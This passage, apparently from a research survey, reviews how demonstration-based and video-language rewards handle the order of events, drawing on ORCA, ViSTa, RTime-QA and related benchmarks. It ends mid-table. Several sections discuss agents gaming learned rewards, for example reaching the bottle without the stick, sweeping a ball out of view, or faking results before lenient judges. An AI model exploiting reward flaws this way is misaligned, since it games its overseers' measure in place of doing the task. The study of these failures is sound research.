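ORCA clearly performs best with sped-up demonstrations. The paper reports a 4.5-fold improvement over TemporalOT. ORCA also scored about three times as high as the threshold tracker, which did better than TemporalOT.

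The results are stronger evidence about timing than about order. Optimal transport ignores order at any speed, so that can't explain its fall from 0.47 to 0.04. It probably fell because it gives every demonstration frame an equal share of the agent's time, which is a poor fit when most of the task happens in a few frames. At normal speed, it came within 0.10 of ORCA, probably because most of these tasks can be done in only one order.

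Another experiment varied the speed of randomly chosen demonstration segments on three of the tasks. TemporalOT got much worse with any change in speed, while ORCA stayed ahead throughout. ORCA did worse with slowed-down demonstrations than with sped-up ones. When its agents failed, they usually followed the general movement of the arm but missed details, such as lining up the gripper with the object.

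Huey and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to stand while moving its arms into four different positions. The demonstrations were ten frames interpolated between the starting pose and the final one. Out of 120 steps, the agents spent these averages in the target pose:

| Reward | Successful steps |
|---|---|
| ORCA without pretraining | 62.7 |
| ORCA with pretraining | 43.3 |
| Optimal transport | 14.7 |
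| RoboCLIP | 11.9 |
| Threshold tracker | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 6.6 |
| DTW | 5.1 |

The paper again compares ORCA with TemporalOT and reports a 6.6-fold improvement. The improvement over plain optimal transport is about threefold. Pretraining with TemporalOT lowered ORCA's average here because TemporalOT almost never worked, so the half of training spent on it was largely wasted.

Ordinary image encoders were too noisy for the humanoid, and training failed with every rule for combining the frames. Huey and colleagues therefore trained a network on about 9,000 images to predict joint positions, and measured distances between those predictions. They also added a reward for staying upright. The success test checked only the final pose, so these tasks do not show whether the agent went through the intermediate poses in order.

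### How much the order constraint adds

Three groups have compared TemporalOT with plain optimal transport on overlapping sets of MetaWorld tasks, using demonstrations at normal speed. Their results disagree about how much the order constraint helps:

| Study | Optimal transport | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, nine tasks | 36% | 61% |
| Dong and colleagues, nine tasks | 44% | 50% |
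| Huey and colleagues, ten tasks | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The first two rows are success rates and the third is the share of the demonstrator's return, so only the gaps within a row are comparable. Fu and colleagues found a large gain, but their method also averages distances over several frames. When Huey and colleagues applied the same averaging to all the frame-matching rules, the gain disappeared, so the averaging may account for part of the original improvement.

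The middle row comes from *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025), which also reports results for two simpler rules. The first rewards the agent for being close to any demonstration frame, and it succeeded on none of the nine tasks. The second compares the agent's frame at each step with the demonstration frame at the same step. With some smoothing, it reached 49%, about the same as TemporalOT.

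Dong and colleagues conclude that respecting time makes closeness to the demonstration useful when an agent learns by exploring. But optimal transport ignores order, as the nearest-frame rule does, and it still reached 44%. Unlike that rule, it requires the agent to match the whole demonstration, so the agent cannot settle near one convenient frame. On these tasks, that requirement seems to matter more than order. When the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts instead, the nearest-frame rule often did about as well as the others.

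### Pushing the bottle without the stick

One MetaWorld task lets the agent skip a step. The robot has to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle, but the arm can also reach the bottle without the stick. With a normal-speed demonstration and no pretraining, ORCA's agent reached for the bottle without the stick and scored 0.00. Optimal transport, which ignores order, scored 0.31 on the same task.

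Huey and colleagues explain that the arm starts near the stick, so the early frames resemble those where the demonstrator grasps it. The agent gets partial credit for the grasp without making it, and can then collect high rewards for the later frames.

The cup example shows how partial credit weakens ORCA. Suppose P for a mismatched frame is 0.9 instead of 0.2. The right order then gets 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71, and the reversed order gets 0.81 at every step, or 2.43. The reversed order now gets 90% of the right order's reward, up from 10%. A P this high is realistic because the experiments used λ = 1, which gives two frames with a cosine similarity of 0.9 a P of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90.

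A real demonstration has many more frames, and because ORCA multiplies their match scores, small mismatches compound. Fifty frames that each score 0.99 give a coverage of only 0.61. A slightly different arm path lowers the coverage just as a missing stick does, and the arm fills much more of the image than the stick.

Pretraining solved the problem in this case. TemporalOT's agent did not complete the task in the paper's example, but it spent time on every part of the demonstration, including the part with the stick. Starting from that behavior, ORCA's agent learned to grasp the stick quickly and push the bottle with it. Its score rose to 0.48 with the normal demonstration and 1.25 with the sped-up one.

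Without pretraining, the sped-up demonstration also worked better than the normal one (0.46 versus 0.00). This may be because the first fifth of the task takes up more than half of the frames in the sped-up video. ORCA multiplies one factor per frame, so skipping an early part of the task would lower the reward more.

*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) described a similar failure with optimal transport. A robot had to pick up a basketball and put it in a basket. Instead, it swept the ball out of view and moved its empty gripper to the basket, because most of the later frames still looked like the demonstration. When the researchers used only the first part of the demonstration, the robot quickly learned to grasp the ball.

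When the robot first tried to lift the ball, it usually dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. These attempts received more reward than the sweep early in the episode but much less later. Liu and colleagues therefore started training with a low discount factor, which makes later rewards count for little, and raised it as the agent mastered more of the demonstration. To measure progress, they matched each of the agent's frames to the most similar demonstration frame and found the longest series of matches that moved forward in time. The order of frames thus affected the training schedule but not the reward. In later tests by Fu and colleagues, this schedule did no better on average than a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

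### Later work and the choice of image encoder

*ReGIL* (2026) uses a form of time warping to match the agent's recent frames to one stretch of the demonstration. When several demonstration frames look similar, it favors the latest, so that the agent does not keep matching an early stage. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies optimal transport to whole clips, each represented by a single embedding from a video model. Any sensitivity to order within a clip therefore has to come from the video model, as in RoboCLIP.

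Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) wrote the closest follow-up to ORCA, *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*. They started with robot policies that succeeded about 40% of the time and recorded 500 attempts per task. They then used ORCA to label which of two segments made more progress, and trained the policies on those labels.

Adding up ORCA's rewards over a segment worked poorly, because a segment late in the task scores highly even if nothing happens in it. Luu and colleagues instead subtracted the score just before the segment from the score at its end. They tested both versions with each matching rule on five tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, which include lifting a cube and hanging a tool on a frame. The average success rates were:

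| Matching rule | Sum of scores | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 47% | 75% |
| DTW | 62% | 58% |
| TemporalOT | 42% | 58% |

ORCA was the best rule when the rules used the change in score, but DTW beat it when both used the sum. The same system averaged 42% with CLIP scores in place of ORCA, and 51% with S3D, the model behind RoboCLIP.

A demonstration always shows the steps in some order, even when the goal does not require one. Luu and colleagues also tested tasks such as putting a can of soup and a can of sauce in a basket in either order. A reward based on one demonstration would penalise a robot that chose the opposite order. Their method compares each segment with several demonstrations and keeps the best score, which helps only if the demonstrations include both orders. They warn that the method may misjudge tasks in which the robot must undo some of its progress.

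The choice of image encoder mattered more than the choice of matching rule. On three of the Robomimic tasks, ORCA averaged 86% with R3M, an encoder for robot manipulation, 77% with VC-1, another robotics encoder, and 56% with SigLIP2, a general image-text model. With R3M and the change in score, replacing ORCA with DTW lowered the average on these tasks by about 12 points, and replacing it with TemporalOT lowered it by about 18. ORCA can enforce the order of two subgoals only if the encoder gives them clearly different embeddings. The bottle task shows what an agent may learn when the embeddings are too similar.

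## ViSTa: matching videos to the same steps in a different order

Most of the tasks in the experiments with video and demonstration rewards allow only one order of steps, so the agents' success is little evidence of whether a model recognises order. Wybitul and colleagues built ViSTa to measure this directly, without training agents. A model gets a video and several written descriptions and has to pick the description that fits. In some problems, the descriptions differ only in the order of the steps.

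### The videos

ViSTa contains more than 4,000 videos in eight levels. A level 1 video shows one action, such as opening a door, and a level 8 video shows a sequence of eight actions.

| Environment | Videos | Levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual home | more than 3,000 | 1 to 8 | clips from ALFRED, a dataset of simulated household tasks |
| Real world | more than 900 | 1 to 5, and 8 | mostly filmed by the researchers |
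| Minecraft | 53 | 1 to 3 | mostly recorded by the researchers |

The researchers made the longer virtual-home videos by joining clips from different recordings, so an object sometimes jumps or changes between steps. They expect this to matter little for models that see only a few frames. Most of the real-world videos repeat tasks from the virtual home, which lets researchers compare simulation with reality.

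### General sets and permutation sets

From level 2 upwards, ViSTa has two kinds of problem. One kind, the general set, contains eight or nine videos of different sequences. Each set has a base video, and the others start with the same first few steps, or none of them, and then continue with different actions. One video might show someone opening a drawer and taking out a banana, while another shows them opening the drawer and doing something else.

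A permutation set contains the same actions in different orders, with two videos at level 2 and three at higher levels. The researchers picked the orders at random but left out impossible ones, such as putting down an object before picking it up. Their example includes these two sequences:

- put a fork in a sink, turn the water on, pick up the fork
- pick up a fork from a sink, put it back, turn the water on

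These videos differ in more than the order of their frames. One ends with the fork in someone's hand and the other with the fork in the sink, so the last frame is enough to distinguish them. Only one shows a hand lifting the fork out with the water running. A model that ignores order could therefore solve some permutation problems, which makes them a little easier than a shuffle test.

### How the models choose a description

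Wybitul and colleagues tested three models. For CLIP, they averaged the embeddings of 32 frames and took the cosine similarity with each description. ViCLIP produces a single video embedding from eight frames, and they compared that embedding with each description in the same way.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, received 16 frames and described each one in words. In a separate conversation without the images, it matched the steps of each candidate description to these notes, so it could not use any details the notes left out. It then scored each candidate from 0 to 5. The prompt for the household videos also stressed that the order of the actions mattered more than naming the exact object, a hint that CLIP and ViCLIP did not get.

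Some descriptions tend to score highly with any video, so the researchers standardised the scores. If s(v, k) is the score of video v with description k, they first computed

p(v, k) = exp(s(v, k)) / Σᵢ exp(s(v, i))

and then subtracted the mean of p for that description and divided by its standard deviation:

final(v, k) = (p(v, k) − μₖ) / σₖ

An invented example with two videos shows the effect. The correct answer is A for video 1 and B for video 2.

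| | p for A | p for B | Final score for A | Final score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| Video 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | +1 |

Before standardisation, the model picks A for both videos, but afterwards it picks the right description for each. Standardisation greatly improved the models' results. It also means that on a set with two videos and two descriptions, a model gets either both right or both wrong, unless there is a tie.

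Wybitul and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each description. Their baseline always picks the most common description. Where each description fits one video, the baseline is right for one video in eight or nine on a general set but one in three on most permutation sets, so the same score is much less impressive on a permutation set.

A model can beat this baseline by guessing at random, without understanding order. Under the usual definition of macro F1, always giving the same answer scores about 0.17 on a set of three videos, while random guessing averages about 0.27.

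### Results from late 2024

All three models did better on the general sets than on the permutation sets, even though the general sets have a lower baseline. CLIP and GPT-4o maintained their general scores from two actions to eight, and CLIP did so using an average that discards the order of frames. If only one candidate description mentions a drawer and a banana, a model can match it to the video by recognising those objects.

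On the permutation sets, CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat the baseline. GPT-4o did much better on short sequences, but its score began to fall after four actions, and at eight it was about half its score on the shortest sequences.

A test with long tasks measures order only if the wrong answers differ from the right one only in order. On the general sets, the number of frames and the size of the model mattered most. CLIP improved when it received more frames, and it beat ViCLIP even when both received eight. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this advantage to CLIP's larger size. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that an image model is better for supervising procedures.

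The evidence comes mainly from the virtual home, which has 32 or 33 permutation sets at each level. The real-world scores varied too much to show a clear trend, and the Minecraft part has only 21 videos with more than one action.

### Missing an event or mixing up the order

GPT-4o receives 16 frames per video, which is only two per action in an eight-step video. Its lower score might mean that it confused the order or that it failed to recognise some of the actions, and ViSTa's scores do not show which.

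*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can list the events in a video in order. Each video joined four or eight unrelated clips, for example of someone swimming and then someone eating spaghetti, and the models chose the events from 20 possible categories. Each model received 32 frames. The table shows how often the whole list was correct, what share of the events the model named in any order, and what share it named in the right relative order.

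| Model | Events | Whole list correct | Named in any order | Named in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 80.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 51.7% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 78.0% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 59.3% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 4 | 23.0% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 8 | 0.3% | 79.6% | 57.9% |
| Humans | 4 | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
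| Humans | 8 | 80.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

GPT-4o produced perfect lists much less often with eight events, but it put nearly all the events it recognised in the right order. A model that names each event correctly 92.4% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right about 53% of the time (0.924⁸), which is close to GPT-4o's actual 51.7%. LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, did mix up the order.

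Some of GPT-4o's decline on ViSTa may therefore come from missed actions. However, the two tests are not equivalent, because swimming and eating spaghetti look very different, whereas the steps of a household task often involve the same hand, fork and sink.

Ahn and colleagues found a more serious problem with videos of familiar procedures. They took instructional videos with three to six events, rearranged the events, and asked models to state the order. On one of two datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 41% on the original videos to 2% on the rearranged ones. For 80% of the videos it got right before the change and wrong after it, GPT-4o gave the same order both times. Across the three models and two datasets, this share ranged from 78% to 93%. In one example, the video showed burnt ashes before someone laid out a campfire, but GPT-4o still put laying out the campfire first.

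This tendency would be particularly harmful in a reward. If people normally rinse a cup before shelving it, a model that relies on the usual order may credit a robot with rinsing first even when it shelved the cup first. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) rearranged cooking videos in a similar way and also replaced the video with black frames. Across 12 models, they found that models still answered from the wording of the question when the frames were black.

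### Newer models on pairs of events

The ViSTa scores describe models from late 2024, and newer models do far better on short sequences. In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 579 pairs of actions in real videos, such as turning on a lamp and opening a notebook. For each pair, they chose some sets of four or six frames that show which action came first and others that usually do not. A model can name either action or answer "unclear". The table gives some of the results.

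| Model | Correct when the frames show the order | Correct when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |

The best models now reliably order two visible actions. However, two actions correspond only to ViSTa's level 2, and GPT-4o's performance began to decline after level 4. Feng and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work.

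The right-hand column measures whether a model can detect that the frames do not establish an order, which ViSTa does not test. In ViSTa, GPT-4o had to give exactly one description the highest score, even if its frames had missed the decisive moment. A reward model that cannot detect missing evidence may reward a rinse that never happened. MiniCPM-V4.7 orders actions almost as well as the leading models, but it usually gives an order even when the frames do not establish one.

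Open models were most likely to answer "unclear" when the frames showed neither action. When one action was visible, most of them usually gave an order for the two actions, even though the instructions forbade assuming that an unseen action had happened. Some did this even when they correctly reported, in a separate question, that one action was missing. Letting models reason before answering helped, but it also introduced errors. If a result was already visible in the first frame, such as an object already in place, models often inferred that the action had come first, when it might have happened before the recording or not at all.

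*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for slightly older models. It uses 600 pairs of short videos with nearly the same objects and scenery but different timing. A pair counts as solved only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. Gemini 3 Pro solved 48.2% of the pairs and GPT-5 solved 46.3%, compared with 98.2% for people and 6.3% for guessing.

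Order is only part of that test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 58.3% of pairs about relations between events, which include order, overlap and cause, but only 37.3% of pairs about qualities such as speed and force. These scores came from videos sampled at just one frame per second. The model's overall score rose to 56.2% at five frames per second but fell to 49.7% at ten.

### Processes hidden inside a single action

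Some of ViSTa's level 1 problems also depend on what happened before the final frame. To heat an apple, someone has to put it in a microwave, turn the microwave on, wait and take the apple out. In one of the wrong alternatives, the microwave stays off. A heated apple looks much like a cold one, so a picture of the result does little to distinguish the two cases. CLIP and ViCLIP did poorly on actions like this, and even GPT-4o struggled with heating and cooling in the virtual home, although all three models were good at recognising objects.

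Another set has 100 clips of doors opening and 100 of doors closing, taken from a public collection of web videos. The door passes through much the same positions in both actions, but in the opposite order, so a model that averages frames has to rely on other clues, such as someone standing in the doorway.

Wybitul and colleagues also filmed several similar objects in a row, such as tomatoes or chopsticks, being shuffled for a few seconds. The model has to decide whether the object that started on the left is still on the left. If the objects look identical, the model can't tell from the final image alone.

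Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested this ability on newer models, using 100 animated videos of cups or cards. With three identical objects and five swaps, every existing model they tested scored close to chance, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%. Accuracy dropped substantially after one swap. On an older set of filmed cup games, Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%, but only 31% when Liu and Lee kept just the clips with three identical cups and at least one swap. Many of the excluded clips had cups that were transparent or looked different from each other.

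The model Molmo2 scored more than 90% after Liu and Lee trained it to write out each object's path before answering. The path records where the object was at each moment, so the model does not have to work out all the swaps at once.

The fabric videos come closest to showing how an agent might fool a reward model. In some, a person pins two pieces of fabric together. In others, the pin goes under the fabric, passes through only one piece, or goes through both and comes out again. The fabric in these other videos may look pinned although the pieces are still separate.

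Judging contact of this kind remains difficult. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and had 13 models judge whether each had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. The models also tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous, which an agent faking a result could exploit. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome improved the best model by only about two percentage points.

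### From choosing a description to rewarding an agent

A high ViSTa score would not guarantee a good reward, because ViSTa has the model compare descriptions of the same video, while a reward in reinforcement learning has to rank different attempts against the same description. For example, subtracting a description's average score helps on ViSTa but does not change which of two attempts earns more.

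The videos in ViSTa come from people and existing recordings, not from an agent trying to raise its score. If a model mistakenly gives a high score to one test video in a hundred, exploiting that mistake could become the main strategy of an agent trained on the model's scores.

Recent models still make mistakes that an agent could exploit. In an example from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot drops a product into the wrong basket, undoing its progress on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept raising their progress estimates, which were based on the wrist camera, and Claude's final estimate was full completion.

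A reward can also be too sensitive to order when a task allows several sequences. *RoboValue* (2026) compared valid ways of setting out a tea set and found that models gave the same step substantially different credit depending on when the robot did it. ViSTa's permutation sets cannot reveal this fault because each description specifies one order.

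## Do video-language models use the order of frames? Tests from 2023 to 2026

A model can fail ViSTa's permutation sets because it doesn't recognise the actions or because it ignores their order. *Test of Time* (Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek, 2023) makes recognition easy by using synthetic videos in which one coloured shape appears and then another. The model chooses between two captions that contain the same words, such as "a red circle appears before a yellow circle" and "a yellow circle appears before a red circle", so it can only choose correctly by connecting the order in the text with the order in the video.

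Combining six colours, three shapes and the words "before" and "after" gave 180 video-text pairs. In a control task, the models matched videos of a single event with their captions. The table shows how often each model chose the right caption, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | Single event (control) | Order of two events |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| CLIP2Video | 100.0% | 47.8% |
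| CenterCLIP | 91.7% | 46.1% |
| VideoCLIP | 87.1% | 51.1% |
| Frozen in Time | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| VindLU | 98.0% | 52.0% |
| BridgeFormer | 100.0% | 51.1% |

Six of the seven models recognised single events but did no better than guessing on order. CLIP4Clip also failed the control task, so its result shows nothing about order. When the models had to choose between two videos for one caption, their scores for order ranged from 42% to 52%.

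### Why contrastive training neglects order

Bagad and colleagues trace the failure to contrastive training. If u is a clip, t is its caption and z stands for an embedding, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log [ exp(z_u · z_t) / Σ exp(z_u · z_t′) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions t′ in the batch, including the right one. As with MineCLIP and S3D, objects and scenery are usually enough to rule out the wrong captions. A caption that differs from the right one only in the order of events is almost never in the same batch, and a caption outside the batch does not appear in the formula. The model therefore loses nothing by giving both captions the same score.

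The remedy is to put such captions into the batch. Bagad and colleagues joined two clips from the same video, joined their captions with "before" or "after", and added a copy of the caption with the events swapped:

loss = −log [ exp(z_u · z_t) / (Σ exp(z_u · z_t′) + exp(z_u · z_swapped)) ]

The loss now rises if the model gives the swapped caption a high score. The method also adds videos with the two clips in swapped order, each still playing forwards. The researchers applied it to VideoCLIP, which takes its video features from S3D, the network that RoboCLIP also uses. They updated only the later layers, and training took one to three hours on four graphics cards.

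A separate model was trained and tested on each of four video collections. The table shows how often each model preferred the right caption to the swapped one.

| Collection | Before training | Joined clips only | With swapped captions and clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | 48.1% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
| ActivityNet | 49.6% | 59.7% | 85.7% |
| Charades | 47.1% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Charades-Ego | 53.7% | 60.1% | 68.2% |

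The gains carried over unevenly to other videos. The ActivityNet model, the best on its own collection, chose the right caption for only 52.5% of the videos of coloured shapes, while the Charades-Ego model reached 85.6%. On before-and-after questions about household videos, the four models scored between 50% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. A model can also learn some of the order from the captions alone, because a description of a later event may contain a word such as "then", so Ahn and colleagues removed such words from the captions in their own tests.

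Order was easier to learn when the two events were further apart. The clips were 59 seconds apart on average in ActivityNet and only 6 seconds apart in TEMPO. Bagad and colleagues suggest that distant clips are easier because their scenes and objects differ more. A robot's subgoals often involve the same objects in the same kitchen, which would make their order harder to learn.

### Shuffling the frames of ordinary video tests

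Newer video-language models, which generate text, have access to frame order. Several groups shuffled the frames in existing question-answering tests to check whether the models use it.

Ahn and colleagues shuffled the video frames given to two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. Both models kept more than 82% of their original accuracy on every test they list, and both did slightly better with shuffled frames on one test of long videos.

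These percentages can make the effect of shuffling look smaller than it is, because guessing also earns points. The smaller model scored about 45% on TVBench, a test designed to require temporal understanding. With shuffled frames, it kept 84% of that score, or about 38%, but guessing alone gives 33%. Shuffling therefore removed about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. On EgoSchema, which uses three-minute first-person videos, the model kept 99% of its accuracy, so frame order hardly mattered there.

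Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in seven popular tests. They asked the models the questions first without any video, then with the frames in order, and then with the frames shuffled in two ways.

| Result | Share of questions, by test |
|---|---|
| Both models right without the video | 9% to 35% |
| Both right with ordered and shuffled frames | 21% to 38% |
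| At least one right with ordered frames but wrong after shuffling | 9% to 23% |
| All other questions | 19% to 47% |

The researchers call the questions in the third row "temporal", but the number of questions in that row is only a rough estimate of how many need order. A question could be there because of a lucky guess before shuffling and an unlucky one afterwards, while a question about order that neither model could answer would be in the last row. Still, a model could get a high score on these tests without using order much.

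### What a shuffle test can show

If shuffling a video's frames doesn't change a model's score, the model may be ignoring order, or the question may not require it. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that shuffling hardly changed how well models recognised emotions in video. They took this as a sign of weak temporal modelling, but one frame of a smiling face may be enough to recognise happiness.

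A model may also be able to infer the order of events from what the frames show. If it has the information that someone drank from a glass, it can work out that the picture of the full glass came before the picture of the empty one, even if it receives them in reverse order. It then identifies the sequence of events correctly without needing the order of the frames.

A fall in the score shows that order affects the output, but not how. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, examined whether a model gets the order from the sequence in which it receives the frames or from the frames' position codes. The two normally agree. Rahman reversed the frames but kept their original position codes, so the sequence showed one event and the codes implied the opposite one.

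The table shows two open models' results on questions about the direction of motion, where guessing gives 25%, and about scene changes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model and question | Reversed frames, matching codes: reversed event | Reversed frames, original codes: reversed event | Reversed frames, original codes: original event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, direction | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 8B, direction | 60% | 8% | 67% |
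| Qwen3-VL 8B, scene change | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2 8B, scene change | 78% | 15% | 85% |

Qwen3-VL mostly described the event in the pictures, while Molmo2 described the event implied by the codes, which the video never showed. A shuffle test would not reveal this difference, because both models got worse when the frames were shuffled.

Molmo2 compares all frames in both directions, so the codes are its main source of order. Qwen3-VL compares each frame only with itself and earlier frames, which gives it a second source of order. This difference does not fully explain the results, because a third model, PerceptionLM, works the same way as Qwen3-VL but its results fell between those of the other two.

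Relying on position codes isn't necessarily a problem in a reward model. The agent controls what the frames show but not their codes, and the program that assembles the video normally numbers the frames correctly. An error in that program, such as attaching old codes to stored frames, would affect a model like Molmo2 much more than a model that relies less on the codes.

Rahman also found that having several frames can help more than having them in order. On questions about speed, the full video raised accuracy by 11 points over a single frame, but putting shuffled frames back in order added only one to five points.

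### Tests where the right answer changes with the order

A more informative test changes the frame order so that the right answer also changes. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) asked models whether videos from two sets were playing forwards or backwards. Most of the open models gave the same answer for every video and so scored at chance. GPT-4o scored 53% and 54% on the two sets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51% and 53%.

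This was partly a test of whether a model notices physically odd motion. Xue and colleagues also used videos that look plausible in both directions, such as someone putting down a piece of cheese or picking it up. When GPT-4o had to choose between the captions for the two directions, it was right 69.5% of the time.

Leading models have improved greatly since then. *RTime-QA* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test built from the same collection of reversible videos, and its current version covers models released up to September 2026. The test contains 639 videos and their reversals, with 8,420 questions. Each question appears once with the original video and once with the reversal, with the same four options but a different right answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, which guessing achieves 6.3% of the time.

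The table shows results for the full test and for a hard subset of 428 questions that are difficult to answer from the first and last frames.

| Model | Both right, full test | Both right, hard subset | Hard subset, original videos | Hard subset, reversed videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 64.5% | 94.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 61.7% | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.1% | 64.0% | 93.5% | 67.8% |
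| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 55.6% | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 44.4% | 78.0% | 56.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 28.8% | 15.9% | 59.3% | 33.2% |

The best proprietary models clearly use the order of frames. For short, ordinary events, they usually get both versions right. Open models do much worse, but the stronger ones also use order. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 66.8% to 7.4% when Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames.

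The comparison between proprietary and open models is slightly uneven. Proprietary models received all the questions about a video at once, while open models received them one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the event descriptions on which the questions were based, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed them. The two Gemini models did neither and scored about as well as those two.

On the hard subset, leading models do very well on the original videos but get about a third of the reversed ones wrong. This gap is partly due to selection, because Liu and colleagues kept question pairs that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could not answer from limited information. But the two models not used in the selection show the same gap.

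A bias towards the usual direction of events probably contributes. Given no frames, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 51.5% of the questions about original videos and only 30.4% of those about reversed ones. Rahman found the same bias in six of seven smaller models. For example, when shown a construction video in reverse, which looked like a demolition, models described the building as going up.

Most of these questions are about the stages of one event. Judging whether a robot did one task before another is a different problem, and the evidence on it for the newest models comes mainly from EvOrderBench, which covers only pairs of actions. In another part of RTime-QA, each video joined two events, and either could run forwards or backwards. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 94.8% of the individual questions correctly, but it answered all eight questions about a set of four videos correctly for only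 77.7% of the sets.

### Training models to use order

Xue and colleagues tried to teach models about order with a method called ArrowRL. It uses reinforcement learning on the video model itself, which writes eight answers to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The model also answers the question for the reversed video, and the reward for each original answer is

reward = similarity to the reference answer + α × (1 − similarity to the answer for the reversed video)

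The second term, with α set to 0.5, encourages the model to describe the two directions differently, and the first keeps it from giving answers that are merely different. ArrowRL drops the second term if the answer for the reversed video is already close to the reference answer, assuming that the question does not depend on direction. But a model that ignores order would also give matching answers, so the rule can switch off the term when it would be most useful. The rule still helped. Without it, the average score on the researchers' tests of direction fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

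The base model in that experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 56.2% before training. Training with only the similarity to the reference answer gave 55.6%, and ordinary supervised training on the same data gave 57.4%, so the gain came from the term for the reversed video. Training with that term still did not reliably teach models to recognise backward playback, even though the training included that task. On a set of films, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 50% to 69%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 51%.

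Another kind of reward compares ordered with shuffled frames. *Reasoning as Intersection* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus for a correct answer if the model's accuracy on the ordered frames is at least as high as on the shuffled ones. A model that ignores order has equal accuracy on both, so it gets the bonus whenever it answers correctly. Requiring higher accuracy on ordered frames would push the model harder to use order, but would withhold the bonus on questions that don't need it. Video-R1, an earlier model trained with a reward that favored ordered over shuffled frames, scored at chance when Xue and colleagues asked it which direction a video was playing.

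Training models directly on questions about order has worked better. Liu, Jin and colleagues trained three open models on about 8,600 questions in the style of RTime-QA, using videos that were not in the test. The table shows how often the models answered both questions in a pair correctly.

| Model | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.1% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
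| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.9% | 57.5% | 40.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.6% | 51.3% | 38.2% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, reinforcement learning on the original videos alone worked as well as training on both original and reversed videos. This fits the argument by Bagad and colleagues, because each question already includes the reversed video's answer as a wrong option. The model is therefore trained to reject an answer that is wrong only because of the order of events, even if it never sees a reversed video.

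Some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the questions, since the training and test sets share templates. On TVBench, which has different questions, supervised training left Qwen3.5-9B at about 66%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 70%. Ahn and colleagues also got a narrow gain by training LLaVA-OneVision on detailed event-by-event descriptions and having it describe each video before answering. The model listed four events perfectly in 42% of cases, up from 23%, but its TVBench score did not change.

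In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested more systematically whether reinforcement learning makes models rely on frame order. They trained four open models on questions about computer-generated videos of colliding objects, on frame-order tasks with real videos, or on a mixture of both. The frame-order tasks included putting shuffled frames back in order and deciding whether a video was running backwards. The table shows some of the results on 105 questions about collisions.

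| Model and training | True order | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
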